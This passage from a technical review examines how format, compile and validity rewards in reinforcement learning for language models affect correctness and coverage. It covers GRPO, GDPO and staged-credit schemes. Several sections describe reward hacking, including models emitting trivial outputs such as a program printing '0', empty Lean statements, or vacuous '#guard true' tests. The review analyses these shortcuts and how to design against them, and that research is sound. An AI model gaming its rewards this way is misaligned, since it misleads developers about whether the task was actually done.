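| Qwen-Math 1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen-Math 7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen-Math 72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (further trained) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mistral 7B (mathematical version) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

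Accuracy rose in every case, even though an answer of "0" in the right format would have earned the full reward. Xin and colleagues argue that the models already had the mathematical ability and training only brought it out. Early in training, the solutions became more structured and less repetitive, which helped the models use that ability.

The small gaps in the table are uncertain. One of the three test sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer moves the average by 1.1 points, and the gap for the 7B Qwen model is only 1.4 points. The gaps of 8.3 points for Llama and 5.2 for Mistral are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that rewarding form is a poor substitute for rewarding correctness in some model families.

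It is also unclear how much the reward itself contributed. Xin and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that even random rewards can improve such models, possibly because of clipping, which limits how far each GRPO update can change a token's probability. When they switched clipping off in a run that rewarded both format and moderate length, average accuracy still reached 55.0%. Clipping therefore probably doesn't explain the gains from the combined reward, but they did not run the same check for format alone.

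In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with rewards for both correctness and form. Some prompts asked for the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags, some asked for a marked section in which the model checked its own work, and others left the form open. A correct answer earned 1, and following the requested form earned up to another 1, so form had as much weight as correctness. The check on form counted the required tags but ignored their order.

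Removing the format reward when training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered accuracy throughout, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps. With the format reward, the best checkpoints came at 2,480 and 2,720 steps. Without it, the model mostly did not follow the instructions and wrote in one free style, so the mixture of prompts no longer produced varied solutions.

This is good evidence that an easily earned reward can carry a large weight without displacing correctness. It is weaker evidence for rewarding form in general, because the benefit came through the mixture of prompts. Lu and colleagues did not test a format reward with a single prompt in the same comparison, and they note that training may still collapse if it continues long enough.

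There is much less favourable evidence for programs. Sijwali and Saha ran a 20-problem pilot with a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by imitation, from which they trained three versions using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older relative of GRPO. The imitation model wrote 9 syntactically valid programs. The PPO version that achieved the pilot's only success wrote 12, but the other two wrote only 3 and 5. The pilot had no PPO run with a binary reward, so the staged reward may not have contributed even to that one success.

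The reported average rewards are also lower than the reward formula should allow. The full reward was 0.6 times the staged score plus 0.4 times a security score, and every program received the maximum security score, which contributed 0.40. Each valid program should have added at least 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so a model with 12 valid programs out of 20 should have averaged at least 0.47. Its reported average is 0.41. The imitation model should have averaged at least 0.45, but its reported average is 0.40. These numbers would fit a score based only on the share of tests passed. Either the evaluation did not use the staged formula or it applied the formula incorrectly.

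### What separates harm from help

Agnostics trained Qwen3 4B to write Fortran with a correctness reward alone, and this was enough to raise the model's score on LiveCodeBench from 0 to 15. The usual argument for adding a validity credit is that correct programs are too rare at first to learn from. They were very rare here, since the model solved the Codeforces problems in only 0.09% of attempts before training. If every problem had been equally hard, only about 3% of groups of 32 attempts would have contained a correct program. The reward was zero for the first several steps. The prompt helped, because it included Fortran tips that a stronger model had written after seeing some faulty programs.

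Rewarding only correctness also made the programs more valid. In OCaml, another of the scarce languages, the share of sampled programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. A reward for correctness already favours validity, so a separate reward for validity is useful only if correct programs almost never appear.

This happened to two smaller models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, which did not improve on the Codeforces problems with the binary reward, perhaps because the problems were too difficult for them. Credit for code that runs would have given them something to learn from, but by the break-even analysis it would also have been at its most dangerous. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did not try it on these models. They report that training on short, basic tasks, which is a safer first step, also improved the 4B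 model's Lua and Julia.

Whether a trivial output can earn the credit also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. A program that prints "0" earns the credit for running and an empty theorem earns the credit for compiling, but a bare "0" in the right format would also have earned the format reward in mathematics, where accuracy rose. The difference is how reliably a serious attempt earns the same credit. A model can put the required tags around a full solution as easily as around a guess, so giving up on the problem brings no extra reward. In Lua, Dafny or Lean, each additional line of a serious attempt could introduce an error that stops the program from compiling or running, so a short, empty output is a safer way to earn the credit.

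This may also explain why a format reward can be safe for a model that does mathematics, while a compile reward can be unsafe for a model that barely knows the programming language. A compile reward would be safer for a model whose genuine attempts nearly always run, but such a model would gain little from it.

The remaining difference is how long the credit influences training before every rollout earns it. In the mathematics experiments, the improvement from format was largely over after about 15 steps, which left the model little time to drift towards empty answers. In Tan's run with repeated attempts, a third of the programs still failed to build at the end, so throughout training the credit could still separate programs that built from those that did not.

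Credit for compiling that stops mattering early in training is harmless only if the model got to that point by making serious attempts. The compile-only model in FormaRL also reached a stage where every output earned the reward, but by then it was giving the same empty statement for every problem. Restoring the meaning check at that stage would have made a difference only if the model still occasionally produced a faithful translation for the check to reward.

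## Does falling success over many attempts show that validity has displaced correctness?

A fall in pass@16 does not by itself show that a validity reward has displaced correctness, because success over many attempts often falls even when training rewards only correct answers. The Countdown students took their lower pass@16 as a hint of displacement. That interpretation holds only if the program reward lowered pass@16 more than a correctness reward would have.

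### Coverage can fall without a validity reward

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The mathematics results matter most here because the main set of trained models had received rewards only for correct final answers, not for format. An earlier project had trained these models with GRPO, starting from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

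The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of math problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

A model can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for it by reading each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME 2024 competition, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the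 starting models' lead came from lucky guesses. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a model can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by guessing.

Yue and colleagues also trained models themselves, using six methods, including GRPO and RLOO. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The six methods differed only slightly on either measure, so choosing RLOO probably gave the Countdown students no special protection against this loss.

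Several simple remedies did not remove the gap. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the randomness of the starting model's outputs improved coverage slightly, but the starting model's coverage was still higher. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 also helped only a little. A small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

Success rates on individual problems show how accuracy can rise while coverage falls. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model had more Minerva problems that it solved almost every time and fewer that it solved in only 10% or 20% of attempts, but also more that it never solved. Training had made it reliable on some problems it used to solve only occasionally, but it had stopped solving others.

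Yue and colleagues also concluded from these results that this kind of training adds no reasoning ability beyond what the starting model already has. On AIME 2024, the starting model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. This conclusion is more controversial than the fall in coverage, and later work challenges it.

### A correctness reward does not favour variety

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains why a correctness reward does not preserve variety. If a prompt has several correct outputs, a model that always writes the same one earns an average reward of 1, and so does a model that spreads its probability over all of them.

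A KL penalty breaks this tie. The model then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. As β approaches zero, the best possible policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model. This is the starting model with all wrong outputs removed and the probabilities of the correct ones scaled up in proportion. Of all the policies that are always correct, it is the closest to the starting model.

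Dymetman's example has five possible outputs, and the first three are correct. The last two columns give the formula's results for his policies at two values of β.

| Policy | Probabilities of the five outputs | Correct | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.931 | 0.993 |
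| First output only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.770 | 0.977 |
| Varied, some errors | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Concentrated, fewer errors | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.858 | 0.968 |

The filtered model has the highest score in both columns. If a real model cannot represent it exactly and can only match one of the last two policies, which of them scores higher depends on β, and the order changes at about 0.064. With β = 0.1, the varied policy scores higher. With β = 0.01, the concentrated policy does because its accuracy is five points higher, although it gives 88% of its probability to a single output.

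Dymetman argues that language models are often in this position. A model can easily learn to repeat one correct output, but matching the filtered model requires the right balance of probabilities at every point where correct outputs diverge. He illustrated this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, counted as correct if the first and last symbols match. He restricted the policy to choosing the last symbol based only on the middle one. As β fell, accuracy approached 100%. At β = 0.2, 97% of the probability was on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% was on 000 alone. The same restricted policy could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but only with lower accuracy.

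He presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction for real language models, without a formal guarantee. The prediction fits the general loss of variety, but it does not explain why adding a small KL penalty lowered coverage further in Yue and colleagues' experiment. It implies that coverage should be at least as low without a penalty.

A loss of variety among correct outputs also can't lower pass@k by itself, because a model that always writes the same correct program for a prompt solves it on the first attempt. Pass@k falls only if the chance of success falls on some problems. A correctness reward never rewards failure, so that drop has to be a side effect of training. For instance, the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training that strengthens one approach on one problem can make the model less likely to try a rarer approach that another problem needs.

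### Which problems does training lose?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trace the side effect to continued training on problems the model can already solve. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If a model solves a problem with probability p, that problem contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k. One success in eight rollouts suggests a p of about 1/8, so the problem already contributes almost exactly 1 to pass@256. Even a p of 0.01 contributes 0.92. Further training on such a problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

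They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through about 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding only correctness. The share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went into problems from which the model had little left to learn. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

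Yuan and colleagues then trained only on problems with a particular number of successes in the current eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on both test sets they examined. Training on problems with more successes tended to produce larger declines.

In this experiment, the model could learn even from a group in which all eight answers were wrong. RLOO and GRPO give such a group zero advantage, but here each wrong answer earned −1, and the method did not cancel rewards that were equal across a group. Each update therefore made the eight wrong answers less likely and moved probability to answers that the model had not sampled, some of which were correct.

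This result is also a reply to Yue and colleagues. Total coverage can fall even when a model gains some problems, if it loses more than it gains. Yuan and colleagues tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, mostly in the early epochs, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Some of these gains could be luck, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 500 has a 60% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts. The restricted training is stronger evidence of real gains, since it raised total coverage.

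Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much a small improvement on it would probably add to pass@k. When p increases slightly, 1 − (1 − p)^k rises k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. Since p is unknown, the method averages this factor over the plausible values of p given m successes in n rollouts, treating all values as equally likely beforehand. With n = 8 and k = 16, as in the main experiments, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6, one with a single success 2.1, one with two 0.66 and one with three 0.19. With four or more successes, the weight falls below a cut-off and the problem drops out of the update.

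| Test set | Measure | Starting model | GRPO or plain training | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | pass@1 | 64.5 | 77.5 (GRPO) | 75.6 |
| MATH-500 | pass@256 | 96.2 | 93.0 (GRPO) | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | pass@1 | 28.5 | 39.6 (GRPO) | 37.1 |
| OlympiadBench | pass@256 | 78.5 | 68.7 (plain) | 78.5 |
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 7.4 | 10.8 (GRPO) | 9.9 |
| AIME 2025 | pass@256 | 53.3 | 46.7 (GRPO) | 63.3 |

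Here "plain" means a basic policy-gradient method that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. Gating kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided the loss at k = 256. It clearly exceeded the starting model's coverage only on AIME 2025, where ten percentage points are just three problems. The gated runs also gave less weight to rewards for correct answers, which reduced the loss of coverage even without gating. Stopping after five epochs also recovered part of the coverage, which suggests that the later epochs caused much of the loss. These results come from 7B-scale models and one training set.

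Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looks for the losses among problems that the starting model rarely solves. Zhou calls these boundary problems and defines them as having a success rate below 10% but more than a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, which requires a success rate above about 0.2%. At a rate of 1%, most groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer and give GRPO no learning signal, while updates from other problems continue to change the shared parameters. The model can therefore lose the rare correct solution before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

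To test this, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with three seeds. GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, hardly more than the variation between seeds. The separate study, which sorted 3,000 problems by difficulty for the starting model, found a much larger drop on boundary problems. GRPO lowered pass@256 on these by 39 points, and the trained model failed an average of 654 problems that the starting model had solved.

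Zhou also lists an average of 201 lost problems across all difficulty levels, but the boundary group alone lost 654. Either the two figures describe different sets of problems or one of them is wrong. The concentration of losses among rarely solved problems is plausible and agrees with Yue and colleagues' success rates, but the exact numbers need checking.

Zhou's remedy draws eight answers to each problem from the starting model. Problems with at least one correct answer receive ordinary GRPO training, while on the rest a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, and the order was the same in all three seeds. In the study of boundary problems, it cut the average number lost from 654 to 91.

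In both accounts, overall randomness is too crude a measure, and the losses depend on how training treats individual problems. The accounts also agree on timing. In a single run, Zhou stopped GRPO after 300 of 1,000 steps and got the same pass@1 as at the end and a pass@256 almost two points higher. However, the two remedies treat the same problems in nearly opposite ways.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Zhou |
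|---|---|---|
| No success in eight samples | Train with the highest weight | Hold close to the starting model |
| Frequent success | Leave out of the update | Train as usual |
| Model that supplies the eight samples | The current one | The starting one |

Both methods could work if the main danger is that common wrong answers take over the rarely solved problems. Yuan and colleagues make those wrong answers less common, while Zhou stops them from becoming more common. Comparing the methods directly on the same model would show whether they work for this same reason. Both teams observed the loss, and found ways to reduce it, in training that never rewarded validity separately, which is the important point for the Countdown result.

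### What partial credit could add

A validity reward could still make the loss worse, and the break-even analysis suggests where. In Countdown, a safe program that follows the number rule without trying to reach the target earns more than a serious attempt on problems where accuracy is below about 2.8%. A problem at that threshold contributes only 0.028 to pass@1. Its contribution to pass@16 is

1 − (1 − 0.028)^16 = 0.37

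If the bonus led the model to stop making serious attempts at such problems, the damage would therefore appear in coverage long before it appeared in single-attempt accuracy. For example, if 8 of the 50 test problems were near the threshold and the model gave up on all 8, pass@16 would fall by almost 6 points, the size of the gap between the two Countdown runs. Pass@1 would fall by less than half a point, and a simultaneous gain on easier problems could easily hide that drop.

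Nobody has tested this hypothesis on the Countdown models. The incentive there was also weak by the end of training, because the safe program earned barely more than a serious attempt even on a problem with no chance of success, and RLOO does not enlarge such small differences.

Groups without a correct program can also produce the same result. At a success rate of 2.8%, about 63% of groups of 16 contain no correct program, and in those groups partial credit favours whichever wrong programs earn the most. This could help if those programs are close to a solution and hurt if they are merely safe. The two other Countdown projects fit this explanation, since credit for valid steps lowered pass@16 and credit for near misses raised it, though each project compared only single runs.

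Some evidence from programming suggests that partial credit may change less than expected. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), Zheng, Chambon and colleagues trained models on competitive-programming problems with tests of increasing size. Models that had to pass all the tests, rather than only the small ones, wrote fewer programs that were too slow for the large tests but, on hard problems, more programs that were wrong. The total share of problems solved stayed nearly the same, so the models lay along a trade-off curve between the two kinds of failure.

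Zheng and colleagues then gave a 32-billion-parameter model partial credit that rose in steps of one sixth with the size of the tests it passed. The model ended on the same curve and solved no greater share of the problems. Smoother partial credit did slightly worse. They argue that the stepped reward didn't help because it equals the average of the six pass-or-fail rewards, so it recombines existing information and adds nothing about why a program failed.

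This is only weak evidence against the idea that partial credit always causes extra harm. A program had to give correct results on the small tests to earn anything, so a trivial program that merely ran would usually have earned nothing. The curve also compares slow programs with wrong ones. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues traced a curve between pass@1 and pass@100 by averaging the parameters of a model trained for single attempts and one trained for success within eight attempts, but they did not place the models trained with partial credit on that curve.

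They also used the theory of KL penalties to explain their result, and the same theory gives a rough idea of what rewarding validity would do. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the total to 1. Suppose a starting model solves a problem 2% of the time, writes valid but wrong programs 50% of the time and writes invalid ones 48% of the time. With β = 0.25, a binary reward for correctness would raise the success rate to 53%. Adding a reward of 0.2 for valid but wrong programs would raise it to only 41%.

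In this illustration, success is 12 points lower with the validity credit than without it, which counts as displacement. But success still rises far above 2%, and at this optimum it can never fall below the starting rate, because correct programs keep the highest reward. A problem can become harder to solve than it was before training only if something prevents the model from reaching the optimum. Dymetman points to the limits of the model, and Zhou to the small number of samples. Validity credit could make either limitation worse, but the theory does not show by how much.

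### Measurements that would separate the two effects

The most useful measurement is the success rate on each problem for the starting model and two trained models, one with the validity reward and one without, all using the same prompt and output format. If both trained models stop solving the same rarely solved problems at similar rates, the validity reward is not the cause. If the model trained with the validity reward stops solving clearly more of them across several seeds, the reward has displaced correctness on those problems, even if that model's pass@1 is higher.

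Sixteen samples are too few for this comparison. A model with a success rate of 2.8% fails all sixteen about 63% of the time, so many of the apparent losses would be due to chance. The chance of failing every sample drops to 16% with 64 samples and below 0.1% with 256.

The wrong programs on the lost problems also help test the break-even hypothesis. If it is right, the Countdown run with the validity reward should produce more programs that use every number legally but make no real attempt at the target, such as one that adds all the numbers. The increase should be largest on problems where accuracy was already low. If the model still tries many different combinations and gets them wrong, the hypothesis loses support. A few examples would not settle this, because a plain sum is sometimes a reasonable first guess.

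The number of distinct correct solutions is a different measure from success over many attempts. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that researchers should count variety only among outputs of acceptable quality, since random text is varied but useless. They asked models for 32 programs on each of 108 open-ended tasks and counted two programs as different if they produced different outputs on the same inputs. Models trained with reinforcement learning wrote programs with less varied wording and structure than models trained only by imitation. But they produced more distinct acceptable programs, because more of their programs ran. Their acceptable programs were also more often duplicates.

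Shypula and colleagues could use running without error as the test of quality because their tasks had no correct answer. For Countdown, that test would give the highest possible variety score to sixteen programs that run but produce sixteen different wrong results. The count has to include only correct programs. It should compare their expressions rather than their outputs, since every correct program produces the target, and it should treat trivial rearrangements such as 44 + 19 + 35 and 19 + 44 + 35 as the same solution.

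A fall in this count on problems the model still solves shows diversity collapse, even if pass@k has not changed. The fall does not show that validity has displaced correctness, because a correctness reward can also cause it.

| Measurement | Diversity collapse without displacement | Displacement by the validity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success on rarely solved problems | Falls about equally with and without the validity reward | Ends lower with the validity reward |
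| Wrong programs on lost problems | No extra shift towards safe programs | Possibly more programs that run but avoid the task |
| Distinct correct solutions on solved problems | Fewer in both runs | May fall or stay the same |

Both patterns can appear in one model. If a model trained without the validity reward stops solving three rarely solved problems and one trained with it stops solving seven, ordinary training could account for three of the seven losses, and only the other four would count as evidence of displacement.

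## How can validity be rewarded without displacing correctness?

The simplest safeguard against an easy reward is to give it only when the answer is also correct, as Li and colleagues' gate does. This does not help with validity, because every correct program is already valid. The gated bonus becomes a binary reward for correctness, and the problem of rare success returns.

Relaxing the condition for the bonus doesn't change this much. If the bonus goes to any program that passes at least one test, the program must already have run on that test, so the bonus is partial credit for passing tests. A developer who wants to use validity has to either reward some wrong programs and limit the harm, or obtain valid programs without using a reward.

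### Credit that turns negative once better answers appear

A fixed credit for a flawed answer reinforces that answer only while the credit is above the group's average reward. A well-chosen credit therefore helps while the model produces nothing better, then counts against flawed answers once better ones raise the average above it.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, chose their rewards in this way. They trained two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, to turn a programming problem written in English into a specification in Lean. After imitation training, the models succeeded on only 10.1% and 18.7% of single attempts, and Wang and colleagues expected a binary reward to teach them slowly. They used a staged reward instead, with these main values:

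| Outcome for the specification | Reward |
|---|---|
| Is malformed, or writes special cases for the test inputs | 0 |
| Does not compile | 0.1 |
| Compiles but fails a test | 0.2 |
| Changes the test cases it was given | 0.1 |
| Restates an algorithm instead of a condition | 0.1 |
| Passes those checks, but a language-model judge finds another fault | 0.4 |
| States the right condition, but as a search through a list of candidates | 0.4 |
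| Passes everything | 1 |

A specification that restates an algorithm compiles and passes its tests but earns no more than one that fails to compile, so the reward values don't simply rise from one check to the next. If the problem is to find the largest number in a list, a proper specification requires the result to be in the list and no smaller than any other element. A restated algorithm scans the list and requires the result to equal whatever the scan found. This repeats the program's work instead of independently stating what the program should do.

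To set the reward values, Wang and colleagues replayed groups of 16 rollouts from their own training runs. They kept the outputs, changed the reward for one outcome and recalculated the advantages. One such outcome was a correct but slow program, which earned 0.5 in a companion task where the models wrote the program itself. Suppose a group contains twelve slow programs and four failures worth 0.2 each. The average reward is 0.425, so the slow programs become more likely. If the model writes two fast correct programs instead of two of the failures, the average rises to 0.525 and the slow programs become less likely. If slow programs earned 0.8, the average would be 0.75 and the slow programs would still become more likely.

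In the replays, slow programs given a reward of 0.5 had a negative advantage once two of the 16 rollouts earned full reward, whereas with a reward of 0.8 it took about six. Restated algorithms given a reward of 0.1 had a negative average advantage in every kind of group. With a reward of 0.3, their average advantage would have been positive in groups where nothing passed. A replay can reveal a badly chosen value without another training run, but it can't show what the model would have learned under other values, because different rewards would have led it to write different outputs.

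Wang and colleagues did not study a bonus for validity alone, but the same arithmetic gives a rule for one. Suppose a correct program earns 1, a valid but wrong one earns b, and an invalid one earns 0. In a group of G programs, a single correct program is enough to make the advantage of every valid but wrong program negative if

b < 1/(G − 1)

For a group of 16, the limit on credit for valid but wrong programs is about 0.067. Suppose the group has one correct program, five valid but wrong ones and ten invalid ones. A credit of 0.2 gives an average reward of 0.125, so the valid but wrong programs still score above average. A credit of 0.05 gives an average of 0.078, which puts them below average.

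A bonus below this limit reinforces wrong programs only in groups that contain nothing better. Those groups still need a safeguard, because a program that prints `0` would receive the bonus, and GRPO would scale up even a small bonus by dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues' training method divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, so small differences in reward produce small advantages.

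They also wrote rules against particular shortcuts. A test counts only if it uses something the model has defined, because the line `#guard true` passes without testing anything. The placeholder `sorry` counts as a failure to compile, except in two theorems that the task leaves unproved. Copying the given test cases into a program earns 0, and so does returning a faulty program unchanged in a repair task.

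### Did the staged reward protect correctness?

Training raised both single-attempt success and coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. On 300 held-out problems, the 27B model's pass@1 for specifications rose from 18.7% to 65.7%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and failed only one that the starting model solved. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that coverage fell in mathematics. Coverage may have risen here because the starting model was still weak at its task and had much more to learn.

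However, this comparison is with the model before reinforcement learning, not with a model trained on a binary reward. It shows that both measures can improve greatly when wrong outputs receive partial credit, but they might have improved as much or more without it.

Wang and colleagues applied a binary reward to the stored rollouts. In 37% of the 27B model's groups for writing specifications, no rollout passed every check, so a binary reward would have given no training signal there. The staged reward differed between rollouts in 88% of those groups, which confirms that it gave more signal. However, a model can also learn the wrong thing from more signal.

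A carefully chosen credit can still fail, as it did with the smaller 9B model. As the 27B model trained, slow programs grew from 14.5% of its correct programs to 67.4%, then fell to 0.4% as fast ones appeared. The 9B model found fast programs less often, and about 72% of its slow programs were in groups without a fast correct one, where they kept a positive advantage. If slow programs count as failures, final pass@1 on the programming task drops from 77.1% to 44.7% for the 9B model and from 94.8% to 88.0% for the 27B model. A credit of this kind works only if the model can find the better answer often enough to make the credit's advantage negative.

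### Coarse credit for passing tests

A developer can also move the partial credit from validity to tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, trained models to revise a program over several turns, using feedback from failed tests. The main part of their reward has four levels:

| Share of tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 0 |
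| None | −0.1 |

A program that crashes on every test and one that runs but gets every answer wrong both receive a reward of −0.1, so validity adds no reward by itself. A trivial program that always gives the same output receives a higher reward only if that output happens to pass some of the tests.

Chen and colleagues chose these levels after trying the share of tests passed as the reward. In their preliminary studies, the models learned to keep writing partly correct programs. They give no figures, but the incentives are consistent with this result. A program that passes nine of ten tests gains only 0.1 by becoming correct under the continuous reward, compared with 0.8 under the four levels. Zheng and colleagues also got slightly worse results from smoother partial credit than from a stepped version.

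The disadvantage is that a model that can't yet pass any test gets no help, because all of its programs earn −0.1, whether they run or not. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this by training on problems that a reference model had solved at least once.

### Requiring validity and meaning together

Another approach keeps the main reward binary, requires an answer to be both valid and faithful, and gets the missing training signal from another source. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to translate mathematical problems into Lean. As in FormaRL, the final statement earned a reward of 1 only if both the compiler and a language-model judge accepted it.

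The extra signal comes from self-criticism. Within a single output, the model writes a statement, assesses whether it captures the question, and revises it, repeating this until it is satisfied. A separate judge gives a reward of 1 for each accurate assessment. An output that ends in a wrong statement can therefore still teach the model to recognise its errors. The value credited to each round is

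value of a round = its own reward + γ × value of the next round

where γ discounts later rewards and a cap keeps the value within the range of a single reward.

This extra reward is also a proxy. Because of the cap, a round with an accurate assessment earns the maximum whether or not the final statement is right. In principle, a model could write poor statements, criticise them accurately, and lose reward only for the final statement. The overall results suggest that this did not become the model's main strategy. It scored on average 22.6 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier systems on four test sets. But it differed from those systems in more than its reward, so the gain doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

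A joint condition is also only as reliable as its check of meaning. Chen and colleagues collected 859 expert judgements of whether a formal statement matched its question, and leading language models agreed with the experts 85.8% of the time. People find the task hard too, since 38.5% of the statements that human experts wrote for ProofNet contained an error of meaning.

### Normalising each reward separately

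When a developer adds several rewards together, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of their sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) points out that this discards information. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two binary rewards, and the first rollout earns neither reward. GRPO gives the rollouts the same advantages whether the second earns one reward or both.

Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

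Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) ÷ group standard deviation of rₖ

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Here rₖ is one of the rewards and wₖ is its weight. A final step standardizes A over the whole batch by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

Under GDPO, if a group has no correct program, the correctness reward is the same for every rollout and contributes nothing. The validity reward contributes its normalised advantage times its weight, so a weight of 0.1 gives it a tenth of the influence it would have at a weight of 1. Under GRPO, the weight would cancel out in such a group. With GDPO, this would happen only if almost every group in the batch had no correct program, because the final division would then enlarge the differences again. The developer has to apply the weight after each reward is normalised, because normalisation would cancel a change made inside the reward, such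 as lowering the validity credit from 0.2 to 0.02.

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool use, where a model has to call the right software function in the right format. Over five runs per method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the change that worked for the household-task agent in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never produced the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format signal may have been too weak to learn from. Removing the division can therefore keep a model from learning from a small reward, whether that reward is harmful or useful.

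Normalising each reward separately does not stop a model from learning the easier one first. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on mathematics, rewarding correct answers and answers of no more than 4,000 tokens. Under both GDPO, which normalises the rewards separately, and GRPO, the model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. When Li and colleagues used a method similar to GDPO, the easy reward still displaced correctness, probably because their rewards conflicted more. Many correct solutions fit into 4,000 tokens, but few fit into the 200 that Li and colleagues allowed.

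Liu and colleagues also trained a 7B model on programming problems with a reward for the share of tests passed and a reward for short, fully correct answers. In a second pair of runs, they added a validity reward of 1 for any program that compiled and ran without errors. The table shows the change, in percent, when they added the validity reward.

| Test set | GRPO: tests passed | GRPO: programs with errors | GDPO: tests passed | GDPO: programs with errors |
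|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2 → 68.1 | 25.0 → 20.3 | 68.3 → 67.8 | 23.5 → 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 → 65.6 | 14.1 → 3.9 | 65.8 → 65.6 | 13.2 → 2.5 |
| Codeforces | 68.1 → 69.5 | 7.0 → 2.5 | 71.2 → 69.4 | 5.6 → 1.8 |
| Taco | 45.1 → 44.4 | 37.7 → 30.0 | 48.4 → 45.1 | 36.2 → 28.0 |

The validity reward reduced errors on all four test sets. Under GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three sets and fell slightly on the fourth. Under GDPO, that share fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. The results have no error bars, and the smaller differences may well be noise. Even so, the validity reward mildly displaced correctness under GDPO but mostly not under GRPO.

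One possible explanation is that GDPO gives the validity reward full weight even after errors become rare. If 15 of 16 programs run, the one that crashes gets a validity advantage of −3.87, however much the programs differ in correctness. That could discourage the model from writing ambitious programs that sometimes crash. Under GRPO, larger differences in the share of tests passed would reduce this penalty.

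Neither method caused a collapse, even though the validity reward was as large as the maximum reward for passing tests. Before training, the model already passed between 28% and 47% of the tests on these sets, so it could gain a lot from the other rewards by making serious attempts. The result supports the idea that a validity reward is safest when the model already passes many tests and therefore has less need for it.

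### Fading out the bonus

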